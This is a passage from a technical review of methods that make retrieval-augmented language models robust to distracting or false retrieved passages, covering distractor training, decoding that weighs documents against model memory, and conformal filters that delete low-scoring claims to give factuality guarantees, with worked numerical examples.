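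Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, extend the guarantee from the passages to the answer, but the output is a set of answers instead of one. A calibrated cut-off first selects a set of passages that includes the most relevant one with probability at least 1 − α₁. The model reads each of these passages separately and writes 30 answers to the question. Software groups the answers that have the same meaning and treats the size of a group as the model's confidence in it. A further calibrated cut-off decides which groups to keep, so that when the model has the most relevant passage, a correct answer is among them with probability at least 1 − α₂. The final set combines the surviving answers from all the passages. It can miss the correct answer only if one of the two steps fails, so

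P(the final set contains a correct answer) ≥ 1 − (α₁ + α₂).

Since the model reads each passage on its own, a distractor can't interfere with its reading of the good passage, but it does add wrong answers to the set. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the sets held on average between 5.9 distinct answers (on the TriviaQA questions) and 12.6 (on SQuAD). Li and colleagues had already searched for the best way to divide the permitted error between the two steps, which made the sets about 16% smaller at high targets. The guarantee holds, but the user still has to pick the right answer from the set. For example, when the question is who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, the set contains the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga, Sid Luft, Danny Kaye and Judy Garland.

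The guarantee assumes that the top 20 search results include the most relevant passage and that the model produces a correct answer within its 30 attempts. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions, so their results exclude cases where the search fails completely. The method also takes a lot of computation. They put the typical number of passages per question at around 15, which means generating roughly 450 answers for each.

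These methods all protect against losing good evidence. A developer could instead calibrate on distractors and limit the share that gets through. But the scores of hard distractors and relevant passages overlap, and within that range a stricter cut-off removes more evidence along with more distractors. Selection can therefore shorten the prompt and remove weaker distractors, but some hard ones will still reach the model.

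### Training on hard distractors

If distractors are going to reach the model, one response is to train it on them. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, on 800 questions from Natural Questions. Each training example had a question, the right answer and five passages in random order. The researchers made three versions of the training set, using the same questions but choosing the passages differently:

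- Retrieve: the top five search results.
- Rerank: the top five results after reranking.
- Hard: for half of the examples, one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages they could find or generate; for the other half, the five most distracting passages and no relevant one.

They then tested the models on other questions, with passages drawn equally from the three methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

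| Training set | No relevant passage in the prompt | Relevant passage in the prompt | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrieve | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Rerank | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Hard | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Hard training gave the best overall result, but its advantage over training on reranked results came entirely from questions without a relevant passage. When the prompt contained one, the model scored 3.4 points lower than after reranked training, though still higher than with no fine-tuning. Which training set is better therefore depends on how often the search finds a relevant passage. If the accuracies in the table held, reranked training would be more accurate overall once more than about 78% of prompts contained a relevant passage. In this test, about 63% did.

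The pattern was similar on the other three sets of questions, which the models had not been trained on. On TriviaQA, hard training raised the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy without a relevant passage from 39.8% to 68.9%, compared with 58.4% for reranked training. On PopQA, reranked training did slightly better overall, but the difference was not significant. The smaller model benefited more clearly. Training on ordinary retrieved passages lowered its accuracy without a relevant passage on Natural Questions from 15.2% to 13.3%, while training on hard ones raised it to 21.4%.

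When no passage contains the answer, a model can be right only by remembering or guessing it, and this test counts an abstention as wrong. The hard training set encourages recall, because in half of its examples the model is given five distractors and trained to produce the correct answer. Recall is useful to someone who wants the facts, whatever their source. It is less useful to someone who asked what the documents say, because the better reply would be that they don't contain the answer. Amiraz and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining 68% of answers were abstentions and how many were errors copied from a distractor.

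Training of this kind can also conflict with a filter. It may enable the model to answer correctly from memory when the retrieved passages do not support the answer. A verifier that checks claims only against those passages would give the answer a low score, and the filter would delete it.

The results provide little evidence about false documents, because the searches used Wikipedia and none of the four types of generated passage flatly states a wrong answer.

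### Distractors with altered names and dates

Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMRAG*, made training distractors that look more like false documents. They start with a question and the passage that answers it. A language model identifies the people, places and dates in the passage that matter most to the answer, then changes them to produce a second passage in the same style. It also rewrites the question in a more open form, so that both passages seem to answer it. Another prompt rates the new passage from 1 to 5 for how relevant and confusing it is. The software tries up to five times to reach a rating of at least 4, and discards the example if it fails. Each training example contains both passages.

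The researchers trained the base model, Llama-3.1-70B, on about 2,600 of these examples and about 7,800 others that teach it to write a plan, follow it step by step and then answer. The factuality score is the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of answers with false content, so a refusal lowers the score less than an error does. The average score across 12 benchmarks rose from 78.4 to 83.8.

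That average combines the effects of two kinds of training. Kachuee and colleagues separated them only on CRAG, a benchmark that uses web pages. With both kinds, the model answered 62.1% of the questions accurately and 22.9% with false content, and left 15.1% unanswered or incomplete. Without the distractor examples, these figures were 59.3%, 23.2% and 17.6%. By these rates, the distractor examples raised the factuality score by about three points, although the paper reports a smaller gain. False answers fell by only 0.3 points, or about two of the 643 questions, even though Kachuee and colleagues credit distractor training specifically with reducing hallucinations. Most of the gain came from questions that the model would otherwise have failed to answer fully.

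Factuality scores fell on some tests. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, the score dropped from 83 to 71, and the share of answers with false content rose from 6% to 10%. On HotpotQA, where an answer may depend on several documents, the score dropped from 93 to 89. Each test had 100 questions, so the HotpotQA change could easily be chance, but the FinQA drop is less likely to be.

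Every distractor example includes the right passage, so the training teaches a model to choose between two accounts but does not teach it to notice when both are wrong. Kachuee and colleagues also used the documents supplied with the benchmarks and did not run a separate test with planted falsehoods. They acknowledge that synthetic distractors may miss the variety of real ones.

Distractor training may matter more for agents, which search repeatedly and decide what to look up next. *RAGShaper* (2026) trained such an agent on synthetic examples that included distractors. Without the distractors and the related training on noisy searches, its average score for exactly correct answers fell from 48.8 to 33.8. The effect is much larger than on CRAG, perhaps because a mistake in an early search affects every later one.

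### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, does not always help. In the PRISMRAG experiments, training the 70-billion-parameter model on final answers without reasoning lowered its average factuality score from 78.4 to 73.1. Lee and colleagues found larger losses in reasoning models. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

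The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends on whether the final answer is correct. Lee and colleagues argue that this misses part of the problem, because a model can earn the full reward by answering from memory without having found the useful passage. If the answer is wrong, the reward doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or was misled by a distractor.

The Rationale-Aware Reward adds a check on the reasoning. While working through a problem, the model being trained must copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its text. A judge model compares this part with a reference known to be helpful, and the model being trained earns the extra reward only if the two match. Many of the training questions had no such reference, so a language model wrote hints to use instead, and another check removed any hint that gave away the answer.

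The table gives results for Qwen3-4B when each problem came with hard distractors. The first three columns are retrieval tasks, and the next two are competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The last column is the harmonic mean over eleven benchmarks, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores.

| Treatment | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Average |
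|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 30.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 27.1 | 25.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.1 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 9.3 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Outcome reward | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 27.2 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Outcome and rationale rewards | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 33.4 |

Most of the improvement in the average score came from reinforcement learning itself, and the rationale reward added about two points. Gains on the retrieval tasks were small. On MultihopRAG, the model's score rose three points to 32.0, but it had been 75.8 without distractors. On Musique, the outcome reward worked better without the rationale reward.

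Results for the other two models were mixed. With both rewards, Qwen3-30B improved from 41.6 to 44.4 on average, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved on retrieval, from 26.0 to 45.0 on MultihopRAG and from 8.1 to 30.3 on Musique. But DeepSeek scored higher on both retrieval benchmarks with the outcome reward alone, at 47.0 and 34.3. There is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning helps than that rewarding the rationale helps with retrieved documents in particular.

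Part of the gain may be unrelated to distractors. Lee and colleagues report that the trained model also improved on problems without them. They take this as a sign that the skill transfers, but a model that had simply become better at mathematics and science would also improve on those problems.

They attribute the failure of supervised fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases existing abilities. Amiraz and colleagues, whose fine-tuning worked, used models that don't reason at length and tested them only on short factual questions, so they would not have noticed a loss in mathematics or tool use. The fall in PRISMRAG's FinQA score suggests that such losses can occur even when the average score rises.

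Training with the reward also takes more resources. Every question needs a reference for the judge, and for the two smaller models the judge used as many processors as the model being trained. Lee and colleagues generated distractors that had to be irrelevant to the answer, and for retrieval tasks they used the distractors already in the benchmarks. The experiments therefore test whether a model can ignore useless text, not whether it can reject a false document that answers the question.

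### Choosing between documents and memory

Jin and colleagues tested false documents directly. Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, leaves the model and the passages unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of the next token as the model writes. It computes these probabilities in three ways:

- The user branch has the original prompt, with the question, the documents and the user's instructions.
- The context branch has a short extract from the documents and an instruction to follow it.
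- The memory branch has the question without any documents. It averages the results of three differently worded prompts, because a single wording can be unreliable.

Before writing the final answer, the software gets a short preview answer from the context branch and another from the memory branch. It uses the memory answer immediately if the evidence for it is strong. The three memory prompts must largely agree, the memory branch must give its own answer at least three times the likelihood of the context answer, and the user branch must not favour the context answer. (The likelihoods are adjusted for length.)

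In all other cases, the method corrects the answer token by token. The probability of each candidate token *v* becomes

p(v) ∝ p_user(v) × (p_context(v) / p_memory(v))^λ.

A positive λ moves the answer towards the documents, and a negative λ moves it towards memory. In the example of the false page that gives 1812 as the year of Lincoln's birth, with each year treated as one token, the user branch might assign 1812 and 1809 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the context branch 0.9 and 0.05, and the memory branch 0.1 and 0.8. With λ = −0.5, the formula divides the weight of 1812 by 3 and multiplies the weight of 1809 by 4. The odds change from two to one for 1812 to six to one for 1809, the correct year.

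λ stays near zero when the context and memory branches agree. When they disagree, its sign depends on what the user asked for and on each branch's confidence, measured by how concentrated its probabilities are. In truth mode, where the user wants the facts, λ favours the documents only if the context branch is more than about 2.3 times as confident as the memory branch. In strict mode, where the user wants the documents' answer, λ favours memory only if the memory branch is more than nine times as confident as the context branch. The method then shrinks λ if the extract only weakly supports the context answer or if the memory prompts disagree with one another.

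Jin and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks in which the context supports a wrong answer. In the prompt, they warned the models that the context might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. Ordinary RAG still gave the correct answer only 25.8% of the time and repeated the misleading one 57.9% of the time. Intent-Guided Decoding raised correct answers to 58.3% and reduced misleading ones to 22.5%. Refusals and other answers rose slightly, from 16% to 19%.

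Without documents, the same models answered an average of about 68% of these questions correctly, so discarding the documents would have worked better here. But on SQuAD, whose questions depend on a particular paragraph, the models scored 24% to 32% without documents and 77% to 94% with them. The benefit of the method is that nobody has to know in advance whether the documents will help.

In truth mode, Intent-Guided Decoding lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.2 points on the three benchmarks where the documents supported the right answer. Stronger correction recovers more answers from misleading context but increases this loss, and Jin and colleagues found no fixed setting that avoids the trade-off. In strict mode, where following the false context counts as correct, the method generally matched or improved on ordinary RAG. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on one benchmark.

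The parts of the method depend heavily on one another. For Qwen2.5-14B, using one memory prompt instead of three lowered the share of correct answers under misleading context from 73.7% to 54.5%, about the same drop as removing the token-by-token correction. Jin and colleagues also tried replacing the simple word-matching tool that chooses the extract for the context branch with GPT-5. On the benchmarks with sound documents, GPT-5 picked a suitable extract 99% of the time, compared with 83% for the word-matching tool, but the final answers became slightly worse.

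Each token requires five sets of probabilities instead of a single set: one for the user branch, one for the context branch and three for the memory branch. The developer also needs access to those probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide in full, and has to know whether the user wants truth mode or strict mode. The tests always included a document that supported some answer, right or wrong, so they do not cover the case that Amiraz and colleagues trained for, in which every passage is merely related to the question.

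The most important limit is the model's own knowledge. The benchmarks with misleading context mostly tested facts that the models had already learned, so the memory branch could supply the correct answer. It can't do that for questions about a company's internal records or last week's news. If it still gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the final answer can be wrong even when the retrieved document is right.

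## The case for filtering answers with a statistical guarantee

Better retrieval and training make false answers rarer, but they don't guarantee a limit on how many reach the user. Even with Intent-Guided Decoding, models sometimes repeated the misleading answer. Supporters of filtering assume every language model will sometimes be wrong and try to bound the error in what the user sees.

Mohri and Hashimoto argue that in fields such as health and law, an output must be correct with at least a known probability, which the user should be able to choose. Their method removes the least certain parts of the output until the rest is correct with at least that probability.

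This works because a vaguer statement is easier to get right. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct if he was born on any farm or in any town in the state. Mohri and Hashimoto treat a statement as standing for the set of all more specific statements that entail it, and it is correct exactly when the true answer is in that set. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability. Because each statement already stands for a set, they could apply the method to text without listing the sets. The vaguest possible output is an empty one. It makes no claims, so it counts as correct, and the filter can always return it.

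### Setting the threshold

The developer collects *n* questions like those that users will ask, has the model answer them, and then works through these steps:

1. Split each answer into claims and have the verifier score them. A higher score means that a claim is more likely to be true.
2. Label each claim true or false by comparing it with a reference.
3. For each answer, find the candidate threshold, which is the lowest threshold that would remove all of its false claims.
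4. Sort the *n* candidate thresholds and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the filter's threshold.
5. When a new answer arrives, split and score it in the same way, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold, and merge the rest into readable text.

In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with f(c) for the score of claim *c*, the candidate threshold of answer *i* is

T_i = inf{τ : every claim *c* in answer *i* with f(c) > τ is true}.

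An answer's candidate threshold is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. An answer with one convincing false claim therefore has a higher candidate threshold than an answer with ten that the verifier easily recognises as false. If an answer contains no false claims, its candidate threshold is at the bottom of the scale.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write, split and merge the answers. One of their verifiers uses GPT-4's stated confidence in each claim. Another uses GPT-4 to generate five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim. Neither uses retrieved documents, although a verifier in a RAG system can.

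### Why the guarantee holds

The filter's threshold τ is the *k*-th smallest candidate threshold, where *k* = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. A new answer also has a candidate threshold, T_{n+1}, but nobody knows its value without labelling the answer's claims. The filter succeeds, meaning every claim it keeps is true, exactly when T_{n+1} ≤ τ. In that case no false claim scores above τ, so the filter deletes them all.

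Now suppose that the new answer is exchangeable with the *n* labelled ones, and that no two candidate thresholds are equal. If all n + 1 of them were sorted together, T_{n+1} would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It is at most τ when it takes one of the first *k* places. Therefore

P(every kept claim is true) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to *k*, so the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 labelled answers and a 90% target, it lies between 90% and 91%. Ties can only raise the probability, so the lower limit still holds. This is the same argument as for Chakraborty and colleagues' snippets, but with whole answers ranked instead of single snippets.

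The proof does not depend on the quality of the verifier. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, because some false claims in the labelled answers would get high scores and raise the threshold until the filter deleted almost everything. A poor verifier therefore makes the filter delete more true claims. Much of the method's appeal is that developers can replace the verifier with a better one and recalibrate without needing a new proof.

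The proof depends on exchangeability, which is slightly weaker than assuming that cases are independent draws from one distribution. A developer can come close to meeting this condition by taking a random sample of real users' questions and processing them with the same retriever, model, parser and verifier that will handle future questions. The retrieved passages may include distractors, as long as they mislead the model about as often in the sample as later. If the developer switches to another model, or users begin asking about a new subject, the labelled answers may no longer be comparable with the new ones. Chen and colleagues deliberately break the assumption by inserting distractor claims only into the test answers.

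The guarantee also requires correct labels, since otherwise it holds only for whatever the labels measure. The merger must preserve the claims without adding or dropping any. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the separate claims next to the merged text so that users can check this.

### An example with 19 labelled answers

Suppose a developer has labelled 19 answers, scored from 0 to 1, and their candidate thresholds in order are:

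0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.18, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.53, 0.58, 0.62, 0.67, 0.71, 0.78, 0.91.

These numbers are invented. The first three answers had no false claims. For a 90% target, α is 0.1 and the rule selects the ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18th smallest value, which is 0.78. It selects the 16th (0.67) for an 80% target and the 19th (0.91) for a 95% target.

For a 99% target, the rule selects the ⌈20 × 0.99⌉ = 20th smallest of 19 values, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to delete everything. This satisfies the guarantee because an empty answer contains no false claims. With 19 labelled answers, the highest target that allows any output is 95%. A 99% target requires at least 99 labelled answers, and in general a target of 1 − α requires *n* to be at least 1/α − 1.

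Suppose a user asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the model generates this answer: "Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president of the United States, was born on 1 August 1843 in Kentucky. He worked as a lawyer before taking office." The table shows what the filter does with each claim.

| Claim | Score | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th president (true) | 0.97 | kept | kept | kept | deleted |
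| He was born in Kentucky (true) | 0.88 | kept | kept | deleted | deleted |
| He worked as a lawyer (true) | 0.74 | kept | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| He was born on 1 August 1843 (false) | 0.70 | kept | deleted | deleted | deleted |

This answer's candidate threshold is 0.70, the score of the false date. The 80% threshold of 0.67 is too low to remove that date. The 90% threshold removes it, but also removes the true claim about Lincoln's work as a lawyer. The 95% threshold leaves only the claim that Lincoln was the 16th president.

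### What the guarantee covers

The probability in the guarantee is an average over both the questions users ask and the answers that happen to be in the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on 50 questions from each of three sets: biographies, Google queries and competition mathematics. They labelled every claim by hand, then split each set in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of answers with only true claims closely followed the target on average, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A developer who labels 25 answers and aims for 80% could easily see 71% or 89%. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation.

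The average can also hide differences between questions. If half of all questions are easy and the filter always succeeds on them, it can meet a 90% target while succeeding only 80% of the time for someone who asks only hard questions. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conformal Policy Control* that an average guarantee suits decisions about whether to deploy a system across a population. It is less informative about whether a particular output is safe.

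The guarantee also does not cover how much of the answer remains after filtering, or whether what remains is useful. When GPT-4 was asked to write about John Estes, it listed four people with that name, including a blues guitarist, a politician and an American football player. After filtering for an 80% target, only the guitarist remained. A reader looking for information on the football player would learn nothing about him, even though the filter had worked as intended.

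### Differences between topics

It would be better to have a guarantee for each question, but Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, note that this is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. A particular question may never have appeared among the labelled examples, so a method that assumed nothing about how questions resemble one another would have to delete almost everything to be safe. They propose guaranteeing the target for each of several groups chosen in advance, such as medical specialties:

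P(every kept claim is true | the question belongs to group G) = 1 − α, for every group G.

To achieve this, they replace the single threshold with a function of the question's features. They fit the function by quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the candidate thresholds instead of their average. The proof requires the fit to include the new answer, whose candidate threshold is unknown, so the method tries possible values for it. A small random adjustment makes the probability exactly 1 − α.

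Cherian and colleagues tested this on short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how many views a person's page received. With the new method, it stayed close to the target for both popular and obscure people, because the filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. The guarantee in this test was weak because it allowed up to three false claims in each answer. They chose that limit because the scores did not separate true and false biographical claims well.

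Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, consider this procedure nearly impractical because it solves a new optimisation problem for every answer. Their system, Conformal-RAG, divides the labelled examples into groups and calculates a separate threshold for each, so the earlier proof applies within each group. This is much simpler, but the system has to know which group a new question belongs to, and each group needs its own labelled examples. A 95% target for five topics requires at least 19 labelled answers per topic, or 95 in total, and stable thresholds require many more.

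Feng and colleagues reduce the work of labelling by having GPT-4o judge each claim against a known answer and the retrieved documents. They also build the verifier's score from the retrieval itself:

R(c) = max over *j* of [similarity(question, document *j*) × similarity(*c*, document *j*)],

or zero if all the products are negative. A claim scores well if it closely resembles a document that closely resembles the question. For a question about how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail, the claim that there is "no exact wait time specified" was true but scored only 0.231. The threshold for a 75% target was 0.257, so the filter deleted it. It kept a more relevant claim about the advice of Britain's National Health Service, which scored 0.472. But similarity is not support, and the false date of Lincoln's birth could also score well because it resembles the sentence about Robert.

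Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, do without groups. They train a small model to predict from the question's vector how strict the filter needs to be. Their scores *s* measure uncertainty, so the filter keeps a claim *c* in answer to a question *x* if

s(c) / τ̂(x) ≤ q,

where τ̂(x) is the prediction for that question and *q* is a single threshold for all questions. They train the prediction on one set of labelled answers and calculate *q* from another, after dividing that set's candidate thresholds by their predictions. The divided values are still exchangeable with the one for a new answer, so the proof still holds. If the predictions are poor, the results vary more between topics, but the overall guarantee survives.

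The table shows the percentage of filtered answers with only true claims at an 80% target, for five of the eight topics tested.

| Topic | Mistral 7B, single threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, single threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 75.5 | 81.1 | 65.1 | 81.2 |
| Landmarks | 73.3 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Events | 78.0 | 81.5 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| Inventions | 85.6 | 81.0 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
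| Movies | 83.6 | 79.1 | 87.7 | 80.0 |

With a single threshold, Gemma's results ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies. The adaptive version brought every topic within about two points of the target on average, though each topic's results varied more between random splits. It did not make the answers much more informative. For Mistral, the original filter removed 82.2% of correct claims and the adaptive one 82.0%. The adaptive filter removed more claims on topics where the single threshold had been too lenient, and fewer where it had been too strict.

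Ye, Pan and Li, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, also learn a threshold that depends on the question, but their method, like TRAQ, returns a set of answers instead of a single filtered one.

### Accepting a lower probability

Another way to keep more of the answer is to weaken the guarantee where necessary and tell the user. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering the answer for a 90% target deleted nearly all of it. Their level-adaptive method instead predicts the target at which the filter will keep at least 70% of the claims. For this question the target was 63%, and the filter kept almost the whole answer.

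The stated probability has to match what happens in practice, just as it should rain on 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. In tests on several collections of medical questions, the method's stated probabilities were between 50% and 85% and matched the observed rates well. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and another language model had written many of those answers. The probabilities therefore describe agreement with the reference answers more directly than medical truth.

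Telling a patient that medical advice has a 63% chance of containing no errors may not be much use, but it is more honest than presenting the unfiltered answer without a warning. It also leaves the patient with the difficult decision of whether to rely on a detailed answer that has a roughly one in three chance of containing a mistake.

Cherian and colleagues also improved the scores by combining four existing ones and adjusting their weights so that the calibrated filter kept as many claims as possible. At a 90% target on the medical questions, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

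### Limiting the share of false claims

An answer with 20 claims fails Mohri and Hashimoto's standard whether one claim is false or all 20 are. This makes the standard hard for long answers to meet. If each of ten claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, all ten are true only 35% of the time. For all ten to be true 90% of the time, each would need about a 99% chance of being true.

*CiteGuard*, a 2026 method for RAG systems, instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of kept claims that lack support. For each claim, it tests the hypothesis that the claim is unsupported, using a p-value calculated from the verifier's score. In the usual conformal construction, the p-value is approximately the share of unsupported calibration claims that score at least as high as the new claim, so a low p-value is evidence that the new claim is supported.

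A common rule for choosing which claims to keep is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of the *m* claims from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

p_(k) ≤ kα / m,

and keeps the first *k* claims. Suppose that four claims have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.40, and α is 0.1. The limits are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, so the procedure keeps the first three claims.

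The p-values are not independent, because they all come from comparisons with the same calibration claims. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), which applies the same statistics to particle physics, explains that this kind of dependence does not invalidate the procedure. But claims in one answer may also be related in other ways, since a single misread passage can produce several false claims. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which CiteGuard can also use, allows for any dependence. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.08 for four claims. The limits in the example become 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, and only the first claim survives.

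On Natural Questions and FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, 28% to 31% of the claims in ordinary RAG output lacked support. With α at 0.1, CiteGuard brought this below 10% and kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims. Cherian and colleagues kept only 24% to 39% at a 90% target, but they used a stricter standard. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim would fail their standard but meet CiteGuard's. CiteGuard measures faithfulness to the retrieved text, so a claim copied from a false page can pass.

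Prinster and colleagues control the same kind of rate with a single calibrated threshold, using Cherian and colleagues' medical answers. A stricter threshold can make the rate worse. If the filter keeps three true claims and one false one, 25% of the kept claims are false; if it then deletes a true claim, 33% are. The usual conformal argument relies on a stricter threshold never raising the rate. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the strictest threshold, relax it step by step, and stop before the average false share exceeds the target. Their guarantee includes a small allowance that depends on how smoothly the false share changes with the threshold and how much any one labelled example affects the threshold. In their tests, the false share stayed at or below the target at every level, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives they tried.

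Mohri and Hashimoto considered another compromise, which guarantees with probability 1 − α that at least a chosen fraction of each answer's claims is true. They found that it gained little over requiring every claim to be true.

### Measuring what is left

A filter can meet its target by deleting whole answers, so Chen and colleagues measure both accuracy and how much information survives. They use these measures:

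| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Share of filtered answers in which every kept claim is true, counting empty answers as true |
| Power | Average share of true claims that the filter keeps |
| False positive rate | Share of false claims that the filter keeps |
| Correctness | Share of outputs equivalent to the known right answer |
| Non-empty rate | Share of filtered answers that keep at least one claim |
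| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Empirical factuality among non-empty answers only |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of outputs with enough correct information to answer the question |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | Sufficient correctness after filtering, among answers that had enough correct information before it |

The first four were already in use, and Chen and colleagues introduced the others. Suppose a model answers ten questions and a developer tries increasingly strict filters on the answers, with the invented results below.

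| Filter | Non-empty answers | Of these, all claims true | Empty answers | Empirical factuality | Non-empty rate | Non-vacuous empirical factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Moderate | 7 | 5 | 3 | 80% | 70% | 71% |
| Strict | 2 | 1 | 8 | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Delete everything | 0 | – | 10 | 100% | 0% | undefined |

Going from the moderate filter to the strict one raises empirical factuality from 80% to 90%. But the user now gets only two answers, and one of them contains a false claim. The measures are related by

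empirical factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × non-vacuous empirical factuality.

Empirical factuality counts emptied answers as factual, so a system with a non-empty rate of 10% can reach 90% empirical factuality even if every answer the user sees contains a false claim. The conformal guarantee concerns empirical factuality, so it does not rule this out. A reader therefore cannot assume that a filtered answer has a 90% chance of being entirely true.

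Sufficient correctness measures whether the user gets what they asked for. The filtered answer about Lincoln is insufficient because it lacks his date of birth, but the filter did not cause this, since the model never gave the right date. Conditional sufficient correctness therefore excludes this answer. If the model had correctly written 12 February 1809, the metric would include the answer and count it against the filter if the filter deleted that date.

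A filter cannot add information, so sufficient correctness after filtering equals the share of answers that were sufficient beforehand multiplied by the conditional measure, which is the share of those answers that stay sufficient. If 80% of answers are sufficient before filtering and the filter preserves three quarters of those, 60% are sufficient afterwards. Together, the two measures show how much of the failure comes from the model and how much from the filter.

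### The cost without distractors

Chen and colleagues first tested filters under favourable conditions. They used biographies, mathematics problems and Google queries, and gave both the answering model and the verifier sound reference text with no distractor claims added. Usefulness still fell at high targets. On the biographies, every type of verifier they compared kept only a limited share of the true claims at high targets, and many answers came out empty. Giving the verifier the reference text increased the share of true claims kept and, at high targets, the share of non-empty answers, but it did not eliminate the loss of usefulness.

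They conclude that standard measures overstate progress. When the reference contains the answer, an empty response is a failure, but empirical factuality counts it as a success. Mohri and Hashimoto had acknowledged that the threshold could be high enough to leave answers uninformative or empty, and saw better scores as the solution.

Other studies report very different costs, also without deliberately added distractors.

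| Study and answers | Target | What the filter kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto: GPT-4 biographies | 80% | about half of the claims |
| Cherian and colleagues: GPT-3.5-Turbo medical answers | 90% | 24% of the claims, or 39% with improved scores |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues: Mistral 7B answers on eight topics | 80% | 18% of the correct claims |
| Feng and colleagues: biographies, verified with the language model's own confidence | 85% | 13% of the claims |
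| Feng and colleagues: biographies from GPT-4o with retrieval | 85% | 91% of the claims |

The studies used different models, questions and verifiers, so the table is not a ranking of methods. But the two results from Feng and colleagues are easier to compare, because both come from the same set of biographies. Feng and colleagues attribute part of the gain to their score, which uses the retrieved documents, and part to retrieval itself, which led the model to make fewer false claims.

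The second effect comes from how the filter sets its threshold. An answer with no false claims has a candidate threshold at the bottom of the scale. If 90 of 99 calibration answers are free of false claims, the 90th smallest candidate threshold is also at the bottom, and a filter with a 90% target has almost nothing to delete. If only 25 are free of false claims, roughly the rate for GPT-4's unfiltered biographies, the threshold has to be high enough to remove every false claim from another 65. The filter then also deletes the true claims that score no higher than those false ones. Preventing errors before the answer is finished therefore also reduces the number of true claims the filter deletes, provided that the developer recalibrates it on the improved answers.

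## The case that the guarantee fails when distractors appear

A filter's guarantee holds for new answers only if their mistakes are about as hard to catch as those in the labelled answers. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when distractors break this match.

The earlier example with 19 labelled answers shows how this could happen. Its 90% threshold of 0.78 removed the false date of Lincoln's birth. Suppose the model also writes that Lincoln was born in Indiana, where he grew up, instead of Kentucky, and the verifier scores this claim 0.85. The filter keeps the claim. The answer's candidate threshold has risen from 0.70 to 0.85, but the filter's threshold is still 0.78 because it depends only on the labelled answers. The 95% threshold of 0.91 would remove the claim, but it would leave only the statement that Lincoln was the 16th president.

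### Planting false claims in finished answers

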